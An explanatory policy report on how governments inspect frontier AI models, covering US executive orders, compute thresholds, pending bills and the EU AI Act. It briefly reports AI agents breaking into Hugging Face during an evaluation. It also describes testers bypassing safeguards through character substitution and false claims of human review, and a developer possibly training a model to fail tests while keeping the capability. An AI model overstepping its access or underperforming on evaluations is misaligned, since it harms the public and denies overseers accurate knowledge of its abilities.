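# Government inspection of frontier AI models for national security and public health risks

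## What it means for a government to inspect an AI model

A government inspects an AI model when it examines the model, its records or its developer, or has someone else do so, with or without the developer's consent. This report covers frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at the time. A developer is the company that trains such a model and decides whether to release it. An inspection may be little more than a questionnaire, or government testers may examine a model for a month while the developer holds the launch until they reach a verdict. From January 2024, American developers had to answer a government questionnaire. A year later, President Donald Trump revoked the order that required it, and by late 2026 several competing bills were before Congress.

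### Three kinds of harm

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), better known as Executive Order 14110, lists three groups of dangers: risks to security, to "national economic security" and to "national public health or safety".

An attacker could harm national security by connecting a model to hacking tools and directing it at a defence contractor. The model would search the contractor's servers for an unpatched flaw, write code to exploit it and copy weapon designs. Someone with a little training in biology could threaten public health by asking a model to plan work on a pathogen and explain why an attempt failed, which would get them past obstacles that would otherwise have ended the project. National economic security, the least familiar of the three, concerns the systems that an economy cannot do without, such as the power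 grid and payment systems. An attacker might use a model to find a flaw in software that many banks share for settling payments, then shut that software down for a week, leaving wages and suppliers' bills unpaid.

The theft from the contractor and the attack on the banks both require hacking, so one test of a model's hacking ability is relevant to both. But testing the model cannot show how well the banks defend themselves or how quickly they would recover. That is presumably why the White House's order also directed the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure to assess the risks in their own sectors every year, and directed the Treasury to report on how financial institutions should manage AI's cybersecurity risks. A model could also do any of this damage without a malicious user if it acted outside its developer's instructions.

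### From training run to update

A developer makes a frontier model in two broad stages. During pretraining, thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model learns to predict text, code and images. This produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how the model responds. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and refuses dangerous requests. Before training ends, outside evaluators have no finished model to test, but they can test the intermediate copies that developers save. Outsiders can also find out who is training what, where, with how many chips, and whether a thief could reach the weights.

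Testing starts during training and continues afterward. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for flaws. An outsider could repeat the developer's tests, add new ones or just watch. The findings depend a good deal on which version of the model the outsider gets. Developers add safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, to stop a model from giving dangerous help, but a model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one.

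A developer's employees often use a model well before any customer does. They have it write code, run experiments and help to train or test other models, sometimes with access to the company's network. This internal use leaves almost no trace outside the company, so outsiders can examine it only if the developer chooses to share its logs or the law requires it to.

Most developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them watch for misuse, tighten the filters or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights, so anyone can run and alter the model and nobody can recall the copies. Anyone can test a model after release, but for an open-weight model it is too late by then to prevent harm. Developers also retrain their models, loosen or tighten safeguards and connect new tools, often without changing the product name, so an evaluation from March may be a poor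 guide to the model that customers use in September.

### Degrees of oversight

In the lightest kind of oversight, a developer only tells the government that it is training a large model or has acquired the computers for one. Officials can then count the developers, see where the chips are and get their tests ready in time, but they learn nothing about what the model can do.

With disclosure of test results, the developer runs its own evaluations and publishes the findings or gives them to the government. The government can compare companies' results and warn hospitals or banks of coming dangers, but it learns only about the dangers the developer chose to look for. American state laws are mostly at this level. California, New York and Illinois base their frontier-model laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating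 the Frontier* (2026). California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, the lawyer Jonathan Tam writes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*; New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

Access to a model lets government officials test it with their own questions. This is most useful when the questions are secret, because a company without security clearances cannot check its model against what weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies know. The public version's safeguards limit what testers can learn. With a version that does not refuse requests, they can see what the model is capable of, and with the weights, they can retrain it to see what someone who stole it could make it do. Access may be voluntary, as it is under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026.

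Officials who can read internal logs, question staff and visit a data centre can find out things that testing cannot show, such as what a model did during internal use, who can copy its weights, and whether the company disclosed complete test results. In 2024, the American president already had a power of this sort under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute meant to keep industry ready to supply national defence. The Act allowed the president to inspect a company's "books, records, and other writings, premises or property" and to take sworn testimony, as the Commerce Department noted in the Federal Register (2024).

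The last part of inspection is the power to delay or block a model's release. Without it, a government can warn the developer and the public and strengthen defences, but the developer decides whether to release the model. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a November 2026 bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model before release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate it, and possibly 30 more. Developers could generally deploy the model only if they carried out the agency's recommendations, though they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The AI developer Anthropic has drafted a bill with a much narrower power. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce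 Department could act under this bill. The department would have to ask a federal judge, and could do so only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

These powers range from less to more intrusive, but a government need not acquire them in that order. A government that could block a model but had no testers of its own would have to rely on figures from the developer or a private auditor.

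### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made only notice and disclosure compulsory. It covered "dual-use foundation models", which the White House defined as models that are trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and work across a wide range of contexts. To meet the definition, a model must also perform at a high level, or do so after easy modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

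The definition gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control by deception. None of the three is an economic harm as such, so a danger to payments would have had to fall under the hacking example. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. Paul Scharre explained why in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), notes by staff of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank: training a model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but a few hundred dollars of further training can often remove its refusals. He also called the three risks "somewhat speculative" at the time.

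Companies that were developing such models, or showed an intent to, had to give the Commerce Department information on three matters on a continuing basis:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them
- how the models had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done about the results

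The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report test results only if they had already run tests on biological weapons, software exploits, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, or self-replication.

The president needed a statute to compel answers from private companies, and he used the Defense Production Act. Because the Act concerns national defence, the Commerce Department argued in the Federal Register that the defence industry would come to depend on these models, so the government had to know whether they were available, reliable and secure, and had to prepare for their use by adversaries. This argument covers cyberattacks and weapons well enough but fits public health less closely. The order mentions public health, but the Act's definition of national defence does not, so a natural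 reading would have to include it under "homeland security".

The department sent its compulsory survey to companies on 26 January 2024. That week, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, as saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". But companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for the tests, and Buchanan's aim went beyond the powers in the order. Scharre pointed out in the CNAS notes that companies did not need approval before deployment, and that the order left open what would happen if officials found a company's safety measures inadequate. *Action on AI*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Janet Egan and Diletta Milana, listed the lack of funding and enforcement measures among the order's weaknesses.

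In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the one-off survey a recurring requirement. Developers would have sent a notice each quarter covering the next six months and answered follow-up questions within 30 days. The department estimated in the Federal Register notice that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). This ended the order's instruction to the department but did not repeal the Defense Production Act.

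### On either side of 10^26 operations

The definition of a dual-use foundation model depended on what a model could do, which nobody knows for certain before training it. The order therefore used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Until the Commerce Department set other technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (elementary calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

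If one developer had trained a general-purpose model with 1.01 × 10^26 operations and a rival had stopped at 0.99 × 10^26, the two models would probably have been hard to tell apart in use, but the developers would have had very different duties.

| Duty under Executive Order 14110 | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Report training, plans and their protection | Yes | No |
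| Report who holds the weights and how they guard them | Yes | No |
| Report red-team results and remedies | Yes | No |
| Report a large computing cluster | If it has one | If it has one |
| Let the government test the model | No | No |
| Wait for approval before release | No | No |

The rival did not have to report its model, even if its own tests had shown that the model was good at designing pathogens. It might still have had to report its computers, since anyone with a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre with fast enough networking, had to report the cluster's location and computing power. Running at full speed, a cluster at that limit would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a model. Chips rarely run at full speed, and Tim Fist, also in the CNAS notes, assumed 30 per cent of full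 speed and estimated about 40 days. A developer with half the computing power could train the same model in twice the time without having to report a cluster, though it would still have to report the model.

How to count operations was also open to dispute. Training consists largely of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, which the proposed rule of 2024 counted as two operations. A developer that counted it as one could have believed that a training run used 0.6 × 10^26 operations and fell below the threshold, when the department would have counted 1.2 × 10^26 and placed it above.

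According to Scharre, officials set the threshold to cover future models but not existing ones. Leaked information suggested that training OpenAI's GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. By Scharre's figure, the computation used to train large models doubled every ten months, so a fivefold rise would take just under two years. In September 2024 the Commerce Department still held that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The duty must therefore have applied mainly to plans and computing clusters for most of the short time it was in force.

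The Belfer Center brief raised the standard objection that a fixed threshold may miss smaller but powerful models and becomes outdated as developers learn to get more out of each operation. The order partly addressed this by telling the Commerce Department to keep the threshold up to date. The practical argument for counting operations is that a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, so it can give notice months before there is anything to test. A threshold based on measured capability would track the danger more closely, but it could be applied only after someone had tested the model.

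### The testing memorandum of October 2024

Government testing entered American policy through the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), which President Biden issued on 24 October 2024. It made the AI Safety Institute, a new body inside the Commerce Department, the main contact for developers willing to have their models tested before or after release. Within 180 days, and "subject to private sector cooperation", the institute was to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, harmful behaviour by a model acting on its own, and the automated development of other models with the same abilities.

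The memorandum assigned classified testing, which developers could decline, to other agencies. The NSA had 120 days to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks and to finish its first evaluation of a model within 30 days of receiving it. It was to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning that might bring out more dangerous abilities. For chemical and biological threats, the memorandum called only for a pilot project and a roadmap towards classified tests.

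Biden left office before any of these deadlines. The earliest, the NSA's, fell on 21 February 2025, and the one for testing two models fell on 22 April. The order that revoked Executive Order 14110 also began a review of every Biden-era national security memorandum, but Trump did not replace NSM-25 with his own memorandum until June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called the old text outdated and a burden on AI adoption. Interpretations of the new memorandum differ. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a turn from caution to speed, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read the memorandum together with Executive Order 14409, issued the same week, as a sign that the administration had become more cautious. Tam notes that, as of late November 2026, proposals in Congress to require evaluation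 before deployment had not become law.

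## The case for compulsory inspection

Under Executive Order 14409, an American developer can decline to show the government a new model. People who want to take that choice away rely on five premises, though few of them use all five:

1. A dangerous model mostly harms people who neither made it nor bought it.
2. Its developer knows more about it than anyone else does.
3. A developer that holds a model back for testing loses business to rivals that do not.
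4. Governments know things about attackers and weapons that they cannot share with companies or private testers.
5. Some releases cannot be undone.

Proponents of compulsory inspection conclude that governments should examine frontier models, that developers should not be able to refuse, and that the examination should come before release. These conclusions rest on different premises.

### What each premise supports

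A hospital that loses its patient records to an AI-assisted attack did not buy the model and had no say in its release. The developer does not pay for the operations the hospital has to cancel, so it has less reason than the hospital to prevent the attack. This justifies some government action, but liability might work as well as inspection. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued at a Senate hearing in September 2026 that AI companies should pay for the harm their faulty products cause, as other manufacturers do. Liability works less well if the damage exceeds everything the developer owns, or if nobody can prove which model the attacker used.

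The hospital also cannot tell how much danger it is in, because the developer has the test results, the logs of internal use and a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and has commercial reasons not to share them. Someone therefore has to examine this evidence on the hospital's behalf. This is the best argument for having any kind of inspection, though a private auditor could carry it out.

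One reason for a government to do the inspecting is that some of the relevant knowledge is secret. According to MeriTalk, Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey Democrat behind the American AI Security Act, says that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. This reason is much stronger for weapons and cyberattacks than for models that act against instructions, a subject on which companies and non-profit researchers may well know as much as an intelligence agency. It also doesn't require inspection to be compulsory, since developers can agree to classified tests, as Biden's 2024 memorandum invited them to do.

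The case for compulsion depends mainly on competition. Suppose two developers have equally good models and a thorough government test takes a month. If only one waits for the test, its rival has a month to win customers. Each therefore has a reason to skip the test or give the testers only a week, even if both would prefer that everyone waited. A law that makes both wait removes that reason, because neither gains on the other. Rep. Josh Gottheimer argues in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* that Anthropic showed with its Mythos model that "good actors" will work with the government, but nobody can count on every developer to do the same. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

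Compulsory inspection matters more if developers often refuse voluntary review. Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI all had voluntary agreements under which the Commerce Department reviewed some of their models, so outright refusal is not the main worry with the leading American companies. But a developer with an agreement can still offer less time or poorer access when a rival is about to launch, and a legal duty would make the most difference then. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, though, so the whole American industry, rather than a single company, could lose ground while waiting for inspections. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, thinks Congress can guard against the gravest threats without weakening the country's position in the AI race, according to Reuters'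 *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

The case for review before release is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw a model the day an inspector finds a problem, so inspection after release may be enough, except against an attacker who has already got what they wanted. A review just before release comes too late for a model that is dangerous during internal use. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, during an evaluation that involved an unreleased prototype.

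The argument also requires tests that can detect the dangers and officials who would use their powers competently and fairly, neither of which is covered by the five premises.

### From 2023 to 2026

Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made an early version of the argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They stressed that developers may not know what dangerous abilities a model has, because these can appear unexpectedly in training, or only after release, when users find better ways to prompt the model or connect it to new tools. Developers also struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and its abilities can spread quickly through theft, imitation or the publication of weights. The paper proposed safety standards, duties to register and report, and some means of enforcement, such as a licensing system or a regulator that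 can penalise companies.

If developers do not fully understand their own models, a government cannot rely on their documents alone and has to run its own tests. Even so, a review before release may not catch everything, because some abilities show up only afterwards.

The arguments made in 2023 were mostly predictions, but three years later advocates could point to events. In a letter quoted by Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the damage such systems could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." The incident they had in mind is good evidence that a developer can lose control of its agents. It is weaker evidence for a check before release, because it happened during an internal evaluation, to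 which such a check would not have applied. Gottheimer's argument is narrower but harder to answer for the dangers it covers, because a private auditor cannot simply acquire an intelligence agency's knowledge.

### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer announced the American AI Security Act in September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The Commerce Department would work with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials to write regulations for "covered foundation models". For its review before release, the NSA would receive the model and information about its training, the developer's own safety tests and the developer's deployment plans. According to MeriTalk, the reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

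Suppose the bill is law and a developer has finished a model that is good at finding software flaws. The developer wants to launch on 15 March. On 1 March it gives the NSA access and the required documents, which starts the 30-day clock, so the launch will slip unless the agency finishes early. In the third week, testers using a version without refusals get the model to write a working attack on a payment program that many banks use. The testers know from intelligence that a foreign group has been trying to break into that program, but the developer had no way of knowing this. On 31 March the NSA takes its one 30-day extension, which gives it until 30 April.

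On 20 April the agency recommends that the developer block requests of this kind and offer the model's full hacking abilities only to customers it has vetted. The developer needs two weeks to make the changes and launches on 4 May, seven weeks late. If the NSA had sent nothing by 30 April, the developer could have launched on 1 May with the problem unfixed.

Release by default protects developers from an agency that is slow or short of testers, but it leaves the public unprotected when the agency is busiest, for instance if four companies submit models in the same month. The deadline may also affect the recommendations. An official who finds something worrying on day 58 and has no time to understand it can either allow the release or make a broad recommendation, and many would choose the broad recommendation.

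If the developer had planned to publish the weights, the recommended filter would have been useless, because users could remove it. The NSA's only effective recommendation would then have been to keep the weights private. Since the developer would generally have to carry out the recommendations, the review comes close to giving the NSA the power to ban open-weight models.

Finally, suppose that in July the developer retrains the model on more computer code. If this counts as a substantial modification, the NSA gets another 30 or 60 days. If not, the developer can release a more dangerous model under the old review. The definition of substantial modification could therefore matter as much as the length of the review. According to MeriTalk, release and deployment trigger the bill's requirements, so the developer's staff could apparently have used the model for months before the NSA saw it.

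### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, introduced in September 2025, applies earlier in development and gives the government less say over release. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Executive Order 14110. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over the materials needed for the programme, which could include the code, training data and weights. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to begin training such a system, so the department could ask questions long before release and could examine a model that the company never meant to sell.

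No developer could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, and the fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard that a system must meet in the tests. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, and the bill would not require the developer to act on it. In the example above, a company that had cooperated fully could probably have launched on 15 March without blocking the payment attack. This is uncertain because the bill uses the word "participate", and the department might argue that a developer has not participated until the tests are over.

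The bill also covers harms well beyond weapons and hacking, including deception by a model, loss of control, and a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. An evaluator can test whether a model will write an exploit, but it is hard to imagine a laboratory test for damage to the labour market.

The programme is partly meant to work out what permanent rules should look like. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to use the test results to recommend a system of federal oversight to Congress, and it would update the plan every year. The plan's options for dealing with artificial superintelligence could include nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Gathering evidence through a temporary programme is a sensible answer to the objection that nobody yet knows enough to regulate. However,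 the sponsors made the threshold for coverage hard to change. The department could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but until Congress passed a law approving it, the programme would not cover dangerous models that used less computation than the threshold.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new money. It also argues that although the bill would not let the department regulate developers, compulsory disclosure backed by penalties would amount to regulation in practice and would "morph into an active regulatory effort". The sponsors would be unlikely to deny this, since they ask the department to draft the permanent system. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) describes an earlier bill, now defunct, that would have gone further from the start by creating a review office and prohibiting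 the deployment of risky models.

### The European Union's standing power

The EU AI Act lets developers release a model without prior approval, but it gives the European Commission powers that it can use at any time after the model reaches the European market. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The strictest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

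Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents the Act requires a developer to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if those documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office can appoint outside experts and ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

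Under Article 93, the Commission can then tell the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found by an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined for refusing access or giving misleading answers, even if its model is harmless. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. At the minimum rate in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a fine would take more than a year and a half to reach that sum, although the bill sets no upper limit. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the Commission's fines.

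In Europe, the imaginary model would have gone on sale on 15 March. If a bank then reported an attack, the AI Office could have asked for the developer's test results, run its own evaluation and required a filter, perhaps by the summer. By then the attackers might have had access to the model for months. However, the AI Office's powers would still have applied after the July retraining, because they do not depend on whether a modification is substantial.

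The European design therefore addresses the main reason to inspect, which is that developers know more about their models than regulators do, but it deals poorly with releases that nobody can undo. A recall order could remove an open-weight model from the developer's website, but not the copies others had already downloaded. The design also makes little use of secret information, since national security remains the responsibility of the member states and the Commission has no intelligence agency of its own. It only partly relieves the pressure of competition, because fines give every developer a reason to prepare but the first to launch still gains customers.

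The Commission began with written requests for information, first sent in August 2026, that asked developers about their security practices, according to Euractiv's *EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices*. Such requests are inexpensive and work even if the AI Office has few technical staff, but they provide only developers' own accounts. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

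### Who wants compulsion, and what they would gain

In the United States, members of both parties support compulsion. Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar spent September 2026 negotiating a Senate bill, separate from the two above, that would combine parts of the American and European designs. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable care and could send government auditors to test its products, Reuters reports. The government could also block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Another bill would let the homeland security secretary order a developer to slow or shut down a system that could cause a catastrophe (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*).

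Outside Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed requiring developers to pass federal reviews to remain eligible for government contracts. This is a milder form of compulsion, because a company that can do without federal contracts could still refuse. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

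Anthropic has moved further than any other developer toward supporting compulsory testing. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to make developers disclose how they test their models and publish plans for reducing the risks, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that he responded to Executive Order 14409 that month by proposing mandatory third-party testing. Private testers would do most of the inspecting. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could stop a model only by persuading a judge that the model posed a very large and near-term risk, so Amodei's support for compulsory testing is not support for a review by the NSA.

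Compulsory inspection could benefit developers in several ways. A common rule would let a cautious company test thoroughly without losing ground to a hastier one. A federal law might also replace state laws. The Senate negotiators' draft, for example, would stop states from enforcing their own rules on certain AI risks. Compliance is easier for a company with hundreds of safety staff than for a challenger that has just crossed the threshold. And a company whose model had passed a government review could cite that in its defense if someone sued.

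Trump has drawn the opposite conclusion from the companies' requests. In a post linked by Solender, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and he dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. His suspicion is reasonable, but the companies' motives do not settle the matter. A developer might ask for a binding rule because it sincerely wants to wait but cannot do so alone, or because it wants to burden its competitors. The details of the rules a company supports are more informative than its support for regulation in general. A company that wants only to hold back its rivals should favour duties that it already meets and oppose any power to stop its own releases. Anthropic's draft includes such a power, but the threshold is so high that a judge could rarely use it.

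### Prospects in Congress

The elections of November 2026 gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. In their November roundup, Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours who favours strong rules, ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the swing against Republicans. He also cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want safety rules even if those rules slow development.

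The two inspection bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A bill then needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which means four Republicans if every Democrat supports it. Wiblin thinks this is probably achievable. A presidential veto would be harder to overcome. Trump has said that existing powers are enough, and an override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Based on the election figures, that means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects that winning that many votes would require either another event as shocking as the Hugging Face attack or weakening the rules until they did little good.

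Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would leave inspection to private "independent verification organisations", according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026. After the elections, Trahan began rewriting the bill to require more incident reporting and add audits of the use of AI to build new models, and she may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats have not settled who will lead on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, had left open the possibility of a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

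Congress can act without overriding a veto. Wiblin suggests putting money for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, into spending or defence bills that a president would find hard to refuse. Committees can also hold hearings and make company staff answer under oath. He suggests they ask which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training, how much computation they are using, and whether they have run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish. Committees could compel companies to disclose much of what Executive Order 14110 once required them to report, but could not test a model or delay its release.

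## The case for voluntary testing by government

Congress has not passed any of these bills, so the United States tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Supporters of voluntary testing argue that developers share more with a partner than with a regulator, that an agreement can be changed faster than a statute, and that it is harder to train a model to pass secret tests.

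### Partners and regulators

A company that fears a penalty will probably have lawyers check every answer it gives officials, and the answers will include nothing beyond what was asked. Engineers who work alongside government testers can mention that a filter failed last week, which an official might never have thought to ask about. *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a pair of essays by Ferren and Nguyen for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the best account of this view and its limits. Vinh Nguyen writes that the labs lack the national security experience to judge which risks are real, while security officials lack the technical depth to tell new threats from familiar ones. He thinks each can correct the other through "honest exchange rather than performative reassurance".

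Some evidence suggests that developers share more than they must. Rozen and Godoy report in *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that Anthropic gave the Commerce Department's testers unreleased models and detailed documents on known weaknesses. The testers got around safeguards by substituting characters or by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, and Anthropic fixed both problems. No American law required any of this. But this example doesn't show that Anthropic would have shared less under a legal duty, and Matthew Ferren, in his essay, expects the labs to take part partly "to forestall more invasive regulation later". If he is right, the partnership works partly because Congress might replace it with regulation, and developers could share less if that became less likely.

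The argument about speed is easier to support. Nguyen points out that models improve within months, and that evaluators who fall behind will test for old threats. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, only Congress could change which systems are covered, whereas officials can revise a voluntary scheme at any time. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the White House's later agreement with developers for the same flexibility. However, a president can also abandon such a scheme overnight. Congress could get much of the same flexibility by making testing compulsory and letting an agency update the tests and thresholds.

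The case for secret tests is that a developer could train its model to fail or refuse published hacking exercises, and so score below the threshold without the model losing the skill. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, a critical essay, Hickok (2026) accepts that secrecy also keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. These are good reasons for a government to write some of its own tests, but not to make them voluntary, since the NSA could use the same secret tests under Gottheimer's bill.

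The Trump administration's own argument is mostly about competition with China. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president stressed on 29 September 2026 that the administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to set up the testing scheme. Ferren describes its purpose as giving defenders time to use a powerful new model to find and fix flaws before attackers get anything similar.

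First, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures how good a model is at cyber operations. They also set the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the final decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

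The order is slightly unclear about what the director has final authority to decide. It tells the agencies to "determine the threshold" and then gives "such a determination" to the director, which on a literal reading means the threshold. The law firms Ropes & Gray (2026) and Cooley (*AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, 2026) take it to mean the decision on each model, which makes more practical sense.

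The rest depends on the developer. Suppose a company plans to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November:

1. During development, the company can ask the government whether the model is likely to be covered.
2. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the release to "other trusted partners", so from 1 September at the earliest.
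3. The company and the government choose the trusted partners together. In October the partners use the model to look for flaws in their own systems, while a clearinghouse led by the Treasury coordinates the repairs.
4. On 1 November the company releases the model to everyone.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the partners get access, though news reports often say they end at public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company could offer the government a week. The order sets no minimum for the partners' stage either, so the company could release the model to the public a day after the banks received it.

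Suppose that on 20 September the testers get the model to break into a widely used payment program. They can tell the company, which can delay the launch or add a filter, but the order doesn't require the company to do either. Before the signing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, citing anonymous sources, that the order would postpone the question of what to do about a dangerous model, and the signed text does leave that question open.

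Under a final clause, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The clause does not limit the government's other powers. In the same month, the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both off the market until the company had worked with officials on security, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Developers would presumably consider this when deciding whether to submit their next model.

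This helps explain why critics attacked the order from opposite sides. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who complained of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". Both could be right, because a company on good terms with the White House might safely skip the review, while one that had already clashed with it might feel compelled to take part.

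### The draft Trump refused to sign

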